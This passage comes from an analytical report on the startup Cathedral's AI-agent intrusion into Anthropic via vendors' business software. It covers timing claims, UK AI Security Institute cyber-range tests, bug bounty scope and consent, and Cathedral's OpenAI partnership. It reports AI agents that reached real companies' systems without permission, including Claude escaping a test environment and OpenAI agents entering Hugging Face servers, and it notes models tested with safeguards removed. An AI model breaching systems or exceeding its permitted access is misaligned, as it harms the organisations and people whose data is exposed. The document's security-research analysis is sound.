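The accounts would conflict in substance if the successful run used something learned during the failed days. Testing a company's own software often reveals which outside products it buys. A login page may redirect to a vendor's identity service, and an error message may name the product that produced it. Suppose the researchers spent four days compiling a list of Anthropic's vendors this way and then gave it to the agents. An attacker starting from nothing would need the same preparation, so "under 12 hours" would leave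 out most of the work.

They would conflict outright if the draft claimed that the agents started with only Anthropic's name, or that the whole project took less than 12 hours. No press account attributes either claim to the draft.

Failed attempts matter even if the researchers learned nothing from them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 12-hour run has a one in five chance of finding a way into a company. An attacker would need five runs on average, or 60 hours, to get in, but every attacker who succeeded could truthfully report a run that took 12 hours. Anyone who hears only about the runs that worked will think such attacks are faster and more dependable than they are.

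It would also help to know who made the failed attempts. If Cathedral's agents spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software, their failure is about as informative as their later success, because it suggests a limit to what they could do. If people made the attempts by hand, the agents might look better by comparison, but the comparison would be unfair because the agents had a different and possibly much easier target.

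### What the figure leaves out

To interpret the 12 hours, outsiders would need to know when Cathedral started and stopped counting. It could have started when someone launched the agents, when the agents first turned to the vendors' tools, or when they first contacted the vendor whose product let them in. It could have stopped when an agent reported a possible path or when a researcher confirmed that the path worked, which could have been eight hours later if the researcher slept before checking.

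The number of agents matters because many can work at once. Fifty agents running for 11 hours do 550 hours of work. An intrusion done this way would still be fast, and an attacker with enough money could do the same, but it would not mean that one agent can get into a company in half a day.

Human direction can also shorten a run. Much of a search for flaws goes into dead ends, and an experienced tester who checks in every hour can steer the agents away from them. The time would then measure the tester and the agents together. Cathedral's computing bill would help show how many agents ran, but not how much human help they had. Cathedral has not made any of this information public.

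### The UK tests

Controlled tests avoid many of these problems, because the evaluator chooses the model, sets the starting point and counts the failures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model has to break into the network by itself, planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering when something fails.

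In a test that the institute reported in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company with weak defenses. The institute had deliberately left a route for models to find, but Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10.

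Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range so far, has stronger defenses and no planted route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the institute built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of user accounts. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

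Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with standard hacking tools but no login to the company's systems. The institute gave it the goal of taking control of the Windows machines in the research section, and no further guidance. To show that it had succeeded, the model had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
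|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, tested those hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

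The results make Cathedral's figure plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an AI agent can break into at least one fairly well-defended network in much less than 12 hours. But half of Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or more. Outsiders can't judge whether Cathedral's task was about as hard as Zero Energy. If it was, Cathedral's agents were somewhat faster than a typical run of Astra, which came out weeks later.

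*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Cathedral had reported to Anthropic in October, so it presumably used something else. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had made available by then, typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy.

The press coverage of this test was also misleading about time. Constantin's headline gives five hours, which was the fastest of 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this run was not typical. It also criticizes stories claiming that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. The institute took five months to design, build and secure the range, which is not a measure of how long human attackers needed to break into it. Readers could correct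 both mistakes because the institute published the median and described the method, but they cannot check Cathedral's 12 hours in the same way.

The published costs suggest roughly what Cathedral's run might have cost. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. At $10 an hour, one agent working for 12 hours would cost $120, and 100 agents would cost $12,000. A well-funded startup could easily pay either, but far more people could afford a $120 attack, and they could repeat it against far more companies.

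### How the test differs from Anthropic's case

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways. It had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The institute turned off one of Windows' defenses for stored passwords because it did not work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models pose as machines already inside it, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

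Cathedral's researchers presumably started from outside, against a company whose monitoring flagged some of their activity. Security staff can make a great difference. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, used the same plan against two organizations at the same time. Staff at one caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. Nobody responded at the other, and the testers eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

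The testers nevertheless took over the whole Windows network at both organizations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) likewise reports that one of the two defending teams contained the first intrusion but both organizations eventually lost control. Alert defenders may slow an attacker without stopping the attack, and a test without defenders does not measure that delay.

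In other respects, Zero Energy may have been harder than Cathedral's task. It had no cloud services, internet connection or real employees, all of which most companies have. Cathedral's agents got in through vendors' business software, a kind of route the range did not offer. If one of those products had a simple flaw and broad permissions, getting in might have taken much less skill than breaking into Zero Energy did.

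The institute also tested the models without OpenAI's public safeguards, which normally make a model refuse to help with much hacking. OpenAI offers a less restricted version to approved security users, according to Thesis9. Cathedral's agents may have run on a model of that kind, or on one whose weights anyone can download. Repeated refusals would slow an agent down, so times from a test without safeguards may underestimate how long the same work takes with the ordinary product.

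Knowing which model Cathedral used would not be enough to establish how capable its agents were, because the software added to a model also matters. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a test by the American consulting company Booz Allen in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of added software, called a harness, then closed the gap between it and the others. A harness typically gives a model tools, keeps track of what it has tried and signals when to change course. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it may well have a good harness of its own, and a weaker model could then have been enough.

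Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, is more cautious about the model. It found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks but failed to attack fully hardened targets. The UK institute, by contrast, calls Zero Energy a hardened target and says GPT-6 Astra beat it, though the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened." In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This suggests that models had become better at getting in but not much better at staying unnoticed, which would fit Anthropic's claim that it had spotted some of the activity.

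### Intrusions outside simulations

AI models have also got into real organizations' systems by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents involving Claude, and OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission during a test. According to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic began the review that uncovered its incidents after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later wrote that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. So models weaker than the ones that beat Zero Energy could already get into real systems.

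Criminals have had some success too. Yildirim recalls reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents powered by Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack more than 1,200 websites over several weeks, breaking into more than 100 of them, or roughly one in 12. This campaign gives a better sense of the odds than a single success does, because the count includes failures. But business websites are a different kind of target from a leading AI developer's internal systems, and a hacker who attacks 1,200 sites can give up quickly on most of them.

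By December 2026, these cases had shown that an AI agent could get into a serious company in half a day. A reader could reasonably have doubted that early in the year, so the cases remove one reason for doubting Cathedral.

However, they cannot confirm that Cathedral's agents did it in that time. The institute would have got the same results whether Cathedral's run took 11 hours or 11 days, and whether its agents worked alone or with an expert guiding them. 凤凰网's account of Alex Stamos's review does not mention whether he checked the timing. Nobody can simply repeat the run, because the vendors have fixed the flaws. To confirm the figure, an outsider would have to compare Cathedral's own timed records, including those from the failed days, with the logs kept by Anthropic and the vendors.

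## What the bug bounty rules allowed

Anthropic publishes its rules for outside testers, so readers can check part of its complaint about Cathedral against them. The rules support the complaint about vendors' systems and, less certainly, the one about access to data. Readers can't tell from the rules whether Cathedral hid any of its activity.

### Which rules applied

Anthropic runs its bug bounty program through HackerOne, which handles reports from outside testers for many clients. The latest known version of the rules posted there dates from May 7, 2026, and Anthropic may have changed them before October. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed a separate vulnerability disclosure program and sent its users to the bug bounty, so by October only the bug bounty was taking new reports. The change probably explains why reporters used both names.

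A second document, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, presumably also applied in October. It was on the company's website in July 2026, and in December Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still named it as the policy for reports from outside researchers. Anthropic's contact file for people who find flaws links to this policy for the rules and to a HackerOne form for submitting reports.

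Anthropic has also run temporary special challenges. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, asked researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model past its safeguards on almost any subject. The standing program covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks. No press account mentions a special challenge involving business systems, so Cathedral almost certainly worked under the standing program.

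| Subject | Bug bounty rules of May 2026 | What the public knows about Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing | No ban on scanners or AI agents, but testers must avoid tools that create heavy traffic | It used AI agents; their traffic is unknown |
| Identification | Testers must put their HackerOne username in every request | Unknown |
| Other people's accounts | No attacks that compromise their security or confidentiality | Unknown whose accounts or credentials the agents used |
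| When to stop | As soon as the tester has reasonable proof that the flaw exists | Says it kept data access to the minimum |
| Personal and company data | No deliberate access to content, and no downloading or keeping it | Lists salary details, transcripts and Slack messages |
| Reporting | Steps that let Anthropic reproduce the flaw, and any data the tester saw by accident | Filed a report, which Anthropic calls incomplete |
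| Publication | Only after Anthropic's written confirmation | The Post and federal officials saw a draft; any confirmation is unknown |
| Safe harbor | No legal action against testers who, in Anthropic's sole judgment, made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | No reported legal action |

Using AI agents therefore did not in itself break the rules. Anthropic reserves the right to close reports from scanners or AI that are false or theoretical, but this does not apply to a confirmed intrusion.

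The username rule affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for its monitoring. If Cathedral labeled its requests, Anthropic could have found them with a simple search, and flagging them would show little about its ability to catch a real intruder. But requests that reach a company through a vendor's software would normally carry the vendor's labels, not the tester's.

### Vendors' systems

Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, wrote on X that Cathedral's approach was "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party products (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*).

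The Responsible Disclosure Policy supports Graham's position because it excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, including a service provider's system under an Anthropic web address. The May bug bounty rules contain no such sentence, although the rules of the program that Anthropic closed that day did. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a program's scope depends on what it explicitly includes, so the scope list that applied in October would show whether Anthropic had included any vendor's product.

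Under its bug bounty rules, Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for reports of flaws that third parties fix in coordination with it. The offer doesn't give anyone permission to attack those third parties, but a tester who read only these rules might have thought that Anthropic welcomed findings about vendors.

The Responsible Disclosure Policy excludes third parties' systems but not their code, so a vendor's program could have been in scope if it ran on a server that Anthropic operated. Neither company has said where these tools ran. Sales and personnel tools usually run on the vendor's servers, which makes Graham's reading the more likely one.

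### The minimum-access defense

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral says in its defense that it followed best practice in security research and kept data access to the absolute minimum. Anthropic's rule is stricter and requires testers to avoid the content of any communications or data on its systems "unless such access is inadvertent." A tester who deliberately opens one salary record to prove a point has broken that rule, even though they may have kept access to a minimum.

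Cathedral could fairly reply that the rules are in tension. Anthropic requires a working proof for every flaw and lets testers link several flaws in one report to demonstrate their impact. It is hard to prove that a chain of flaws leads to salary data without looking at a salary, though a list of file names or a record of what an account has permission to open is sometimes enough. The ban on compromising other people's accounts is even harder to reconcile with the demand for proof, since most routes into a personnel system involve someone else's account. Read literally, the rules would forbid some of the most useful findings a tester could make.

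The draft's list describes Slack messages as being about advanced models, which is a small clue to how far the researchers went. An agent or a researcher must have seen something to describe them that way, perhaps a channel name, a search result or the messages themselves. Seeing a channel name would be minor, but reading the messages on purpose would break the rule on content.

AI agents make it harder to follow the rule against copying and retaining Anthropic's data. A model must receive a file's text to work with it, and the software around the model commonly saves that text in a log. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text goes there too. An agent could therefore break the rule even if no person at Cathedral read the data.

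It is also unclear when an agent's access counts as inadvertent. Opening a sensitive document was not inadvertent if the researchers told their agents to find such documents, but it might have been if they told the agents to stop at the first successful login and one went further. The instructions would help settle this, but Cathedral has not published them.

### The charge of incomplete disclosure

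Reporters describe this charge differently. 凤凰网 reports two complaints from Anthropic, that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules and that it did not truthfully disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Yildirim combines them, writing that Cathedral broke the rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing, which could include failed attempts to get in.

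Under the rules, testers must explain how to reproduce a flaw and report any data they reached by accident, but they do not have to list every failed attempt. If Cathedral's report described the successful route but left out the days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software, Anthropic might reasonably be annoyed, but it would struggle to identify a rule that Cathedral broke. Leaving out a folder of transcripts that an agent had opened by mistake would clearly break the rules.

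Anthropic has not said publicly what was missing. Publishing the draft the Post saw would not establish this, because the draft may differ from the report Cathedral filed.

The minimum-access defense doesn't address this charge, because a tester can read very little and still conceal part of what they read. None of the press accounts reports a separate reply from Cathedral about disclosure.

### Notice to the vendors and the public

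Anthropic asks testers not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The Post and federal officials had access to Cathedral's draft within weeks of the private report. If Cathedral gave them the draft without Anthropic's written confirmation, Cathedral broke this rule. But Anthropic may have agreed, or someone else may have passed the draft on. The press accounts do not list early publication among Anthropic's complaints, which is weak evidence that Anthropic had agreed or did not much mind.

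Withholding the vendors' names, as Cathedral did, would not satisfy the rule, which covers a flaw's existence as well as its details.

Cathedral also says it notified the vendors whose flaws it used. Vendors are third parties too, but Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws in other organizations' services, and its Responsible Disclosure Policy tells them to follow those organizations' own procedures. Cathedral was therefore right to tell the vendors. Their later repairs fit its account, although Anthropic may also have alerted them. The date of Cathedral's notice is missing. If Cathedral waited until it had finished exploring Anthropic's data, it left the vendors' other customers exposed for longer than necessary.

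### Why Anthropic's permission was not enough

Notice after a test is different from consent before it. The consent problem arises because a vendor's product involves at least two companies:

1. Anthropic controls its own servers, so it can let outsiders attack them.
2. A vendor controls the servers that run its product, and those servers may hold many customers' data. Paying to use the product does not normally entitle Anthropic to let strangers attack it.
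3. A tester therefore needs the vendor's permission to attack the vendor's servers. Some vendors give it through their own bug bounty programs.
4. The vendor's permission may not extend to customers' records. A tester who wants to follow the flaw into Anthropic's data needs Anthropic's permission for that step.

Cathedral used flaws in more than one product, so it may have needed permission from several vendors. It could have had that permission through the vendors' own programs, but no press account mentions it.

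Other companies warn testers about the same problem. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to take legal action over good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy, but tells testers it cannot bind third parties whose systems their research involves. Anthropic also accepts this limit in its own research. Its policy on flaws that Claude finds covers closed-source software, whose code the maker keeps private, only where Anthropic has "obtained appropriate authorization."

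### What federal prosecutors look at

Breaking a company's program rules is not automatically a crime. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the findings primarily to make the products concerned, or their users, safer.

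A researcher can meet that standard without following every rule of a bug bounty program, and even without the owner's consent. Having permission and following the rules would still be useful evidence of good faith. The department also warned that calling something research does not automatically excuse it, and gave the example of people who look for flaws to extort the owners.

The published facts mostly favor Cathedral here. It reported the flaws to Anthropic, says it told the vendors, and has not publicly named them. No press account suggests it demanded money for its silence. It had a commercial interest in the publicity, but so do most security companies that publish their findings. A prosecutor would probably need more than that to show bad faith. Evidence that Cathedral had kept Anthropic's data, or used it for something other than security, would be far more damaging.

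The policy guides only federal prosecutors. A vendor could still sue, and Anthropic's safe harbor would not prevent it. Cathedral could not count on the safe harbor against Anthropic either, because Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* recommends a more neutral approach, in which companies and testers who disagree about good faith look to common best practices in security research. Cathedral invokes this standard, but outsiders would need Cathedral's records to apply it.

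### Following a flaw into a customer's data

Suppose a tester in a company's bug bounty program notices that the company records its sales meetings with a vendor's tool. The tester opens a trial account with the vendor and sees that each recording's web address contains a number. Changing the number might bring up somebody else's recording.

The tester should first check whether the vendor permits testing. If it does, the tester can open a second trial account, make a recording there, and try to play it from the first account. If the recording plays, the tester has proved that the tool doesn't check who owns a recording, without seeing anyone else's data.

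Deciding whether to try other numbers is harder. The tester could probably find one of the company's sales meetings that way and show that the flaw affects the company, which would make the report much more striking. But the vendor may have agreed only to tests between the tester's own accounts, and the company's rules may exclude vendors' systems altogether. The tester could also bring up meetings of other customers, who haven't agreed to any testing.

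The tester should stop there, report the flaw to the vendor, and tell the company that its recordings may be exposed. If the company doubts this, it and the vendor can agree to a further test in writing. The company could then make a dummy recording and give the tester that recording's number. Playing it would prove that the company's recordings were exposed, without revealing a real meeting.

If a tester stops, the company may dismiss the report as theoretical or decline to pay a bounty for a flaw in a vendor's product, and the vendor may be slow to answer. A startup that stopped at this point could announce only that it had found a flaw in a meeting recorder, which would attract far less attention than announcing that it had gotten into Anthropic.

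## Cathedral's reputation and the OpenAI partnership

Cathedral had more reason than most security firms to want attention. The public could judge it only by its founders, investors and plans, because it had no publicly known work until October 26, 2026. A week later, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defenses. The intrusion at Anthropic may have won Cathedral the job, but the timing alone does not establish that.

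### Founders and investors

Cathedral's four founders are Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, all formerly of DOGE. Kliger, the chief executive, was the Pentagon's chief data officer after leaving DOGE. While in that job, he took part in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained research from Silicon Valley's leading AI developers, 凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, he was also involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

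Kliger's background suggests two possible reasons for testing Anthropic. Kliger had studied the theft of AI research and might well have worried about security at every leading developer, which fits the motive that Cathedral's defenders give. Kliger had also opposed Anthropic in a legal dispute and might have been glad to embarrass it, though no press account offers evidence of this. That second motive would not change the technical findings, which Anthropic partly confirmed, but it matters more for claims that rest on Cathedral's word, such as how little data the researchers looked at.

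By July 2026, Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The large venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the investment and took board seats. 凤凰网 identifies the board members as Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, prominent investors who had supported President Trump and DOGE.

The investors agreed on that valuation before the intrusion became public, and most likely before it happened. The Next Web attributed the price to confidence in the founders' government relationships, since the company had disclosed no revenue or contracts. It also noted that the founders had recently held senior positions at agencies they planned to sell to.

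The founders planned to sell the government offensive operations, which would involve breaking into the systems of adversaries such as China. Cathedral was also looking to buy or partner with a data center company so that it would have its own computing power for this work. Its intrusion into Anthropic was close to a demonstration of the service it planned to sell.

### Federal contracts

As of late October, three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral for cybersecurity work, according to 凤凰网's account of what the anonymous senior administration official told the Post. The administration was also working with the company on exercises that simulate conflicts involving AI. 凤凰网 does not name the agencies or give the value of the contracts.

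"Recently" could mean before or after the intrusion. If the agencies signed first, they hired Cathedral for its founders' backgrounds or for work the public doesn't know about. If they signed afterward, the report circulating in the government may have helped persuade them. The lack of disclosed contracts in July doesn't show which came first, because security companies often keep government work quiet.

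The same official revealed the contracts and was alarmed by how quickly the researchers had got in. The alarm may be sincere despite the administration's ties to Cathedral, since a government worried about AI developers' security would naturally hire such a company and take its findings seriously. But because the official is unnamed, readers can't tell whether this person had any technical expertise or had helped to hire Cathedral.

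### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then put the company on a list of suppliers banned from federal systems, according to 凤凰网. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic was still in a legal fight with the government over military use.

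Relations were not entirely hostile, and the government evidently still wanted to hear from Anthropic about the dangers of its models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had visited the White House the week before that report to brief senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview. The White House had asked its Office of the National Cyber Director to coordinate the response to the model, and was drawing on the National Security Agency's expertise.

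The conflict gave both sides a stake in how the public understood the intrusion. Officials who thought a private company should not set limits on the military could use evidence that Anthropic struggled to protect its own internal messages, and Anthropic had a reason to call Cathedral's national security claims exaggerated. So neither the official's alarm nor Anthropic's dismissal is strong evidence by itself.

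Cathedral's researchers had reached personnel records and internal messages at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the same administration that was hiring Cathedral. None of the press accounts suggests that Cathedral gave Anthropic's data to the government, and the draft that officials saw may have only described it. Still, Anthropic would have had good reason to ask what Cathedral had opened, what it had kept and who had seen it, which may help explain why Anthropic complained about incomplete disclosure.

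### What the intrusion did for Cathedral

After October 26, Cathedral had evidence of its abilities that few startups its age could offer customers. A leading AI developer had confirmed the intrusion, and Alex Stamos had judged the problem significant. His judgment carried extra weight because the Post, not Cathedral, had asked for the review.

The same news story carried Anthropic's complaints about Cathedral's conduct, which different customers would weigh differently. An agency that wants to get into a foreign network mainly cares whether Cathedral can do it, and a foreign target has no bug bounty rules to break. A company that invites Cathedral into its own systems also has to trust it to stay within agreed limits and report everything it touches. OpenAI is that kind of customer, so its decision to work with Cathedral is more surprising than the agencies'.

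### OpenAI's announcement

In the sprint OpenAI announced on November 2, Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defenses. OpenAI says it chose Cathedral because the company brings "differentiated expertise and approaches," an explanation that does not mention Anthropic.

OpenAI quotes Kliger, who praised it for "setting an important example by partnering with outside security firms." Kliger added, "Every company should be thinking about how to put these capabilities to work." Cathedral's draft report had told American companies to treat its findings as a warning. Kliger's remark adds a commercial argument to that warning, since Cathedral sells the kind of help a worried company might want.

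The word "partnering" doesn't establish whether OpenAI is paying Cathedral. In Wright's headline, OpenAI "hires" the founders, but OpenAI didn't mention a fee when it described the work. Cathedral would benefit even without a fee, because having worked with a second leading AI developer would help it win other customers.

Kliger also expects the researchers to test fixes. OpenAI handles fixes through what it calls the Defense Factory, which grew out of its earlier sprint and uses AI agents for much of the repair work. A new finding triggers an automatic investigation, which merges duplicate reports and tests whether an attacker could use the flaw. The system then sends a tested repair, with supporting evidence, to the team responsible for the affected software. After the team installs the repair, a separate test checks that it worked. If Cathedral's findings go through the same process, OpenAI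 will have a record of which ones were real.

The sprint could avoid much of what Cathedral and Anthropic argue about. OpenAI and Cathedral can agree beforehand on which systems the researchers may attack and what they should do if they find private data. Because the researchers will use OpenAI's models, OpenAI may also be able to record how many agents ran, what each one did and how often a person stepped in. Outsiders lack those details about the intrusion at Anthropic. The researchers would still need vendors' permission to test vendors' systems.

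The announcement also promoted OpenAI's products. 钛媒体's *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作*, a Chinese news brief, reports that OpenAI repeated a promise of $1 billion in subsidies over six months to help front-line security staff get and use its AI. OpenAI restricts its specialized cybersecurity models to approved users through a program called Daybreak. When it expanded the program in August, it added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorized research into software flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A security company that shows what it can do with OpenAI's models is useful advertising for both the subsidies and Daybreak.

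### Higher bounties for independent testers

OpenAI raised its bug bounties at about the same time. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) covers both the new rewards and the sprint.

OpenAI now pays a basic reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Exceptional critical findings can earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

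OpenAI had already raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). The headline figure rose because of bonuses, which can add up to 72 percent to that maximum. Testers with less exceptional findings may notice the change more, because the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

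Some bonuses depend on the quality of the report. OpenAI says a reliable working demonstration helps its engineers because it isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker could use it and with what effect. But paying extra for a convincing demonstration could also tempt testers to open more private data than they need to. Other bonuses go to testers who participate repeatedly, or who test newly launched features during short campaigns.

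OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet rewarded and promised to make up the difference on rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. The increase did not depend on Cathedral, which suggests that OpenAI was seeking more outside help in general.

### The earlier intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI had been the target of a similar test. On July 25, 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining two critical flaws. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the date from Hacktron's account of the work.

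凤凰网 places the intrusion in September because the news came out that month. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* attributes it to three researchers. Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) says they needed less than 72 hours, though that figure, like Cathedral's 12 hours, depends on when the timing starts.

On November 6, OpenAI announced that it would also work with Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes that work as separate from the sprint with Cathedral.

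| | Hacktron | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Company it got into | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date of the intrusion | July 25, 2026 | Unpublished |
| Date the public learned of it | September 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Way in | Two critical flaws used together | Flaws in vendors' business software |
| What it reached | Several employees' ChatGPT accounts | Sales, personnel and IT systems, and by its own account Slack messages |
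| AI model | Claude | Unnamed |
| Time claimed | Under 72 hours | Under 12 hours |
| OpenAI's announcement | November 6 | November 2 |
| Work for OpenAI | Testing connections to third-party services | Testing OpenAI's defenses in a sprint |

OpenAI chose to work with Hacktron even after Hacktron had embarrassed it, so it would hardly be deterred by Cathedral having embarrassed a competitor.

### OpenAI's other reasons to seek testers

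Hacktron's intrusion came during a bad period for OpenAI's security. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the company's own research infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Brockman concluded that old, neglected software hides serious flaws at every company and that defenders must find them before attackers do. He also noted that other companies had begun releasing models that have hacking abilities and weights anyone can download.

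At the end of September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gave a more damaging account of the months before that incident. It describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Independent researchers had also reported several security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company said that it was committed to safety and that it acted promptly on reports.

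In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty. The arrest added to the impression that OpenAI's security needed improvement, although outside testers looking for software flaws would not necessarily catch someone hiding a recording device.

More criticism followed on November 3, the day after OpenAI announced the sprint. According to EconoTimes, Reuters cited five people familiar with the company in a report on concerns that employees had raised before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Reporters usually ask a company for comment before publishing such a story, so OpenAI may have known it was coming. Even without that story, OpenAI had plenty of reasons by late October to show the public that it was inviting outside testing.

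OpenAI had used outside testers before. When it raised its top bounty in 2025, it was already working with SpecterOps, which later helped build the UK institute's Zero Energy range. SecurityWeek reported that SpecterOps was to carry out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems.

### Did the intrusion win the partnership?

The timing is the main evidence that the intrusion helped Cathedral get the partnership. OpenAI announced the partnership seven days after the Post's story, and Cathedral had no other publicly known success. OpenAI also announced partnerships that week with two companies that had each recently used AI to break into a leading AI developer's systems, which suggests that it regarded a successful intrusion as a qualification.

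But a week is a short time to choose a partner, check its trustworthiness and agree on what it may attack. With Hacktron, OpenAI took at least 48 days from the first public reports of the intrusion to the announcement. If it moved at a similar pace with Cathedral, the talks began in September or earlier. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had to deal with Hacktron's findings in its own systems before it could comfortably advertise a partnership. The sprint was also still being planned on November 2, so OpenAI may have announced an outline and left the difficult details for later.

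OpenAI could have heard of Cathedral in other ways. Cathedral's funding had been in the news since July, its investors were well known in Silicon Valley, and its chief executive had worked on AI developers' security at the Pentagon. OpenAI might also have valued Cathedral's good relations with the administration, though it did not give this as a reason.

The division of work is weak evidence that OpenAI did not want Cathedral mainly for what it did at Anthropic. Cathedral got into Anthropic through vendors' software, so testing OpenAI's connections to third-party services would have been the obvious job for it, but OpenAI asked Hacktron to do that. Cathedral may still test such connections during the sprint.

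The intrusion could also have prompted talks before October 26, but only if OpenAI had heard about it privately. Cathedral reported the intrusion privately to Anthropic 8 to 32 days before OpenAI's announcement. If Cathedral used the intrusion to impress OpenAI during those weeks without Anthropic's written permission, it told a competitor about flaws that Anthropic's rules required it to keep confidential. There is no public evidence that it did, and OpenAI could have heard about the intrusion from someone in the government or from the Post.

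Most likely, OpenAI was already looking for outside testers and the intrusion made Cathedral a more attractive choice, or at least a more attractive one to announce. Neither company has published the dates of their first contact and their agreement, which would show how much difference the intrusion made.

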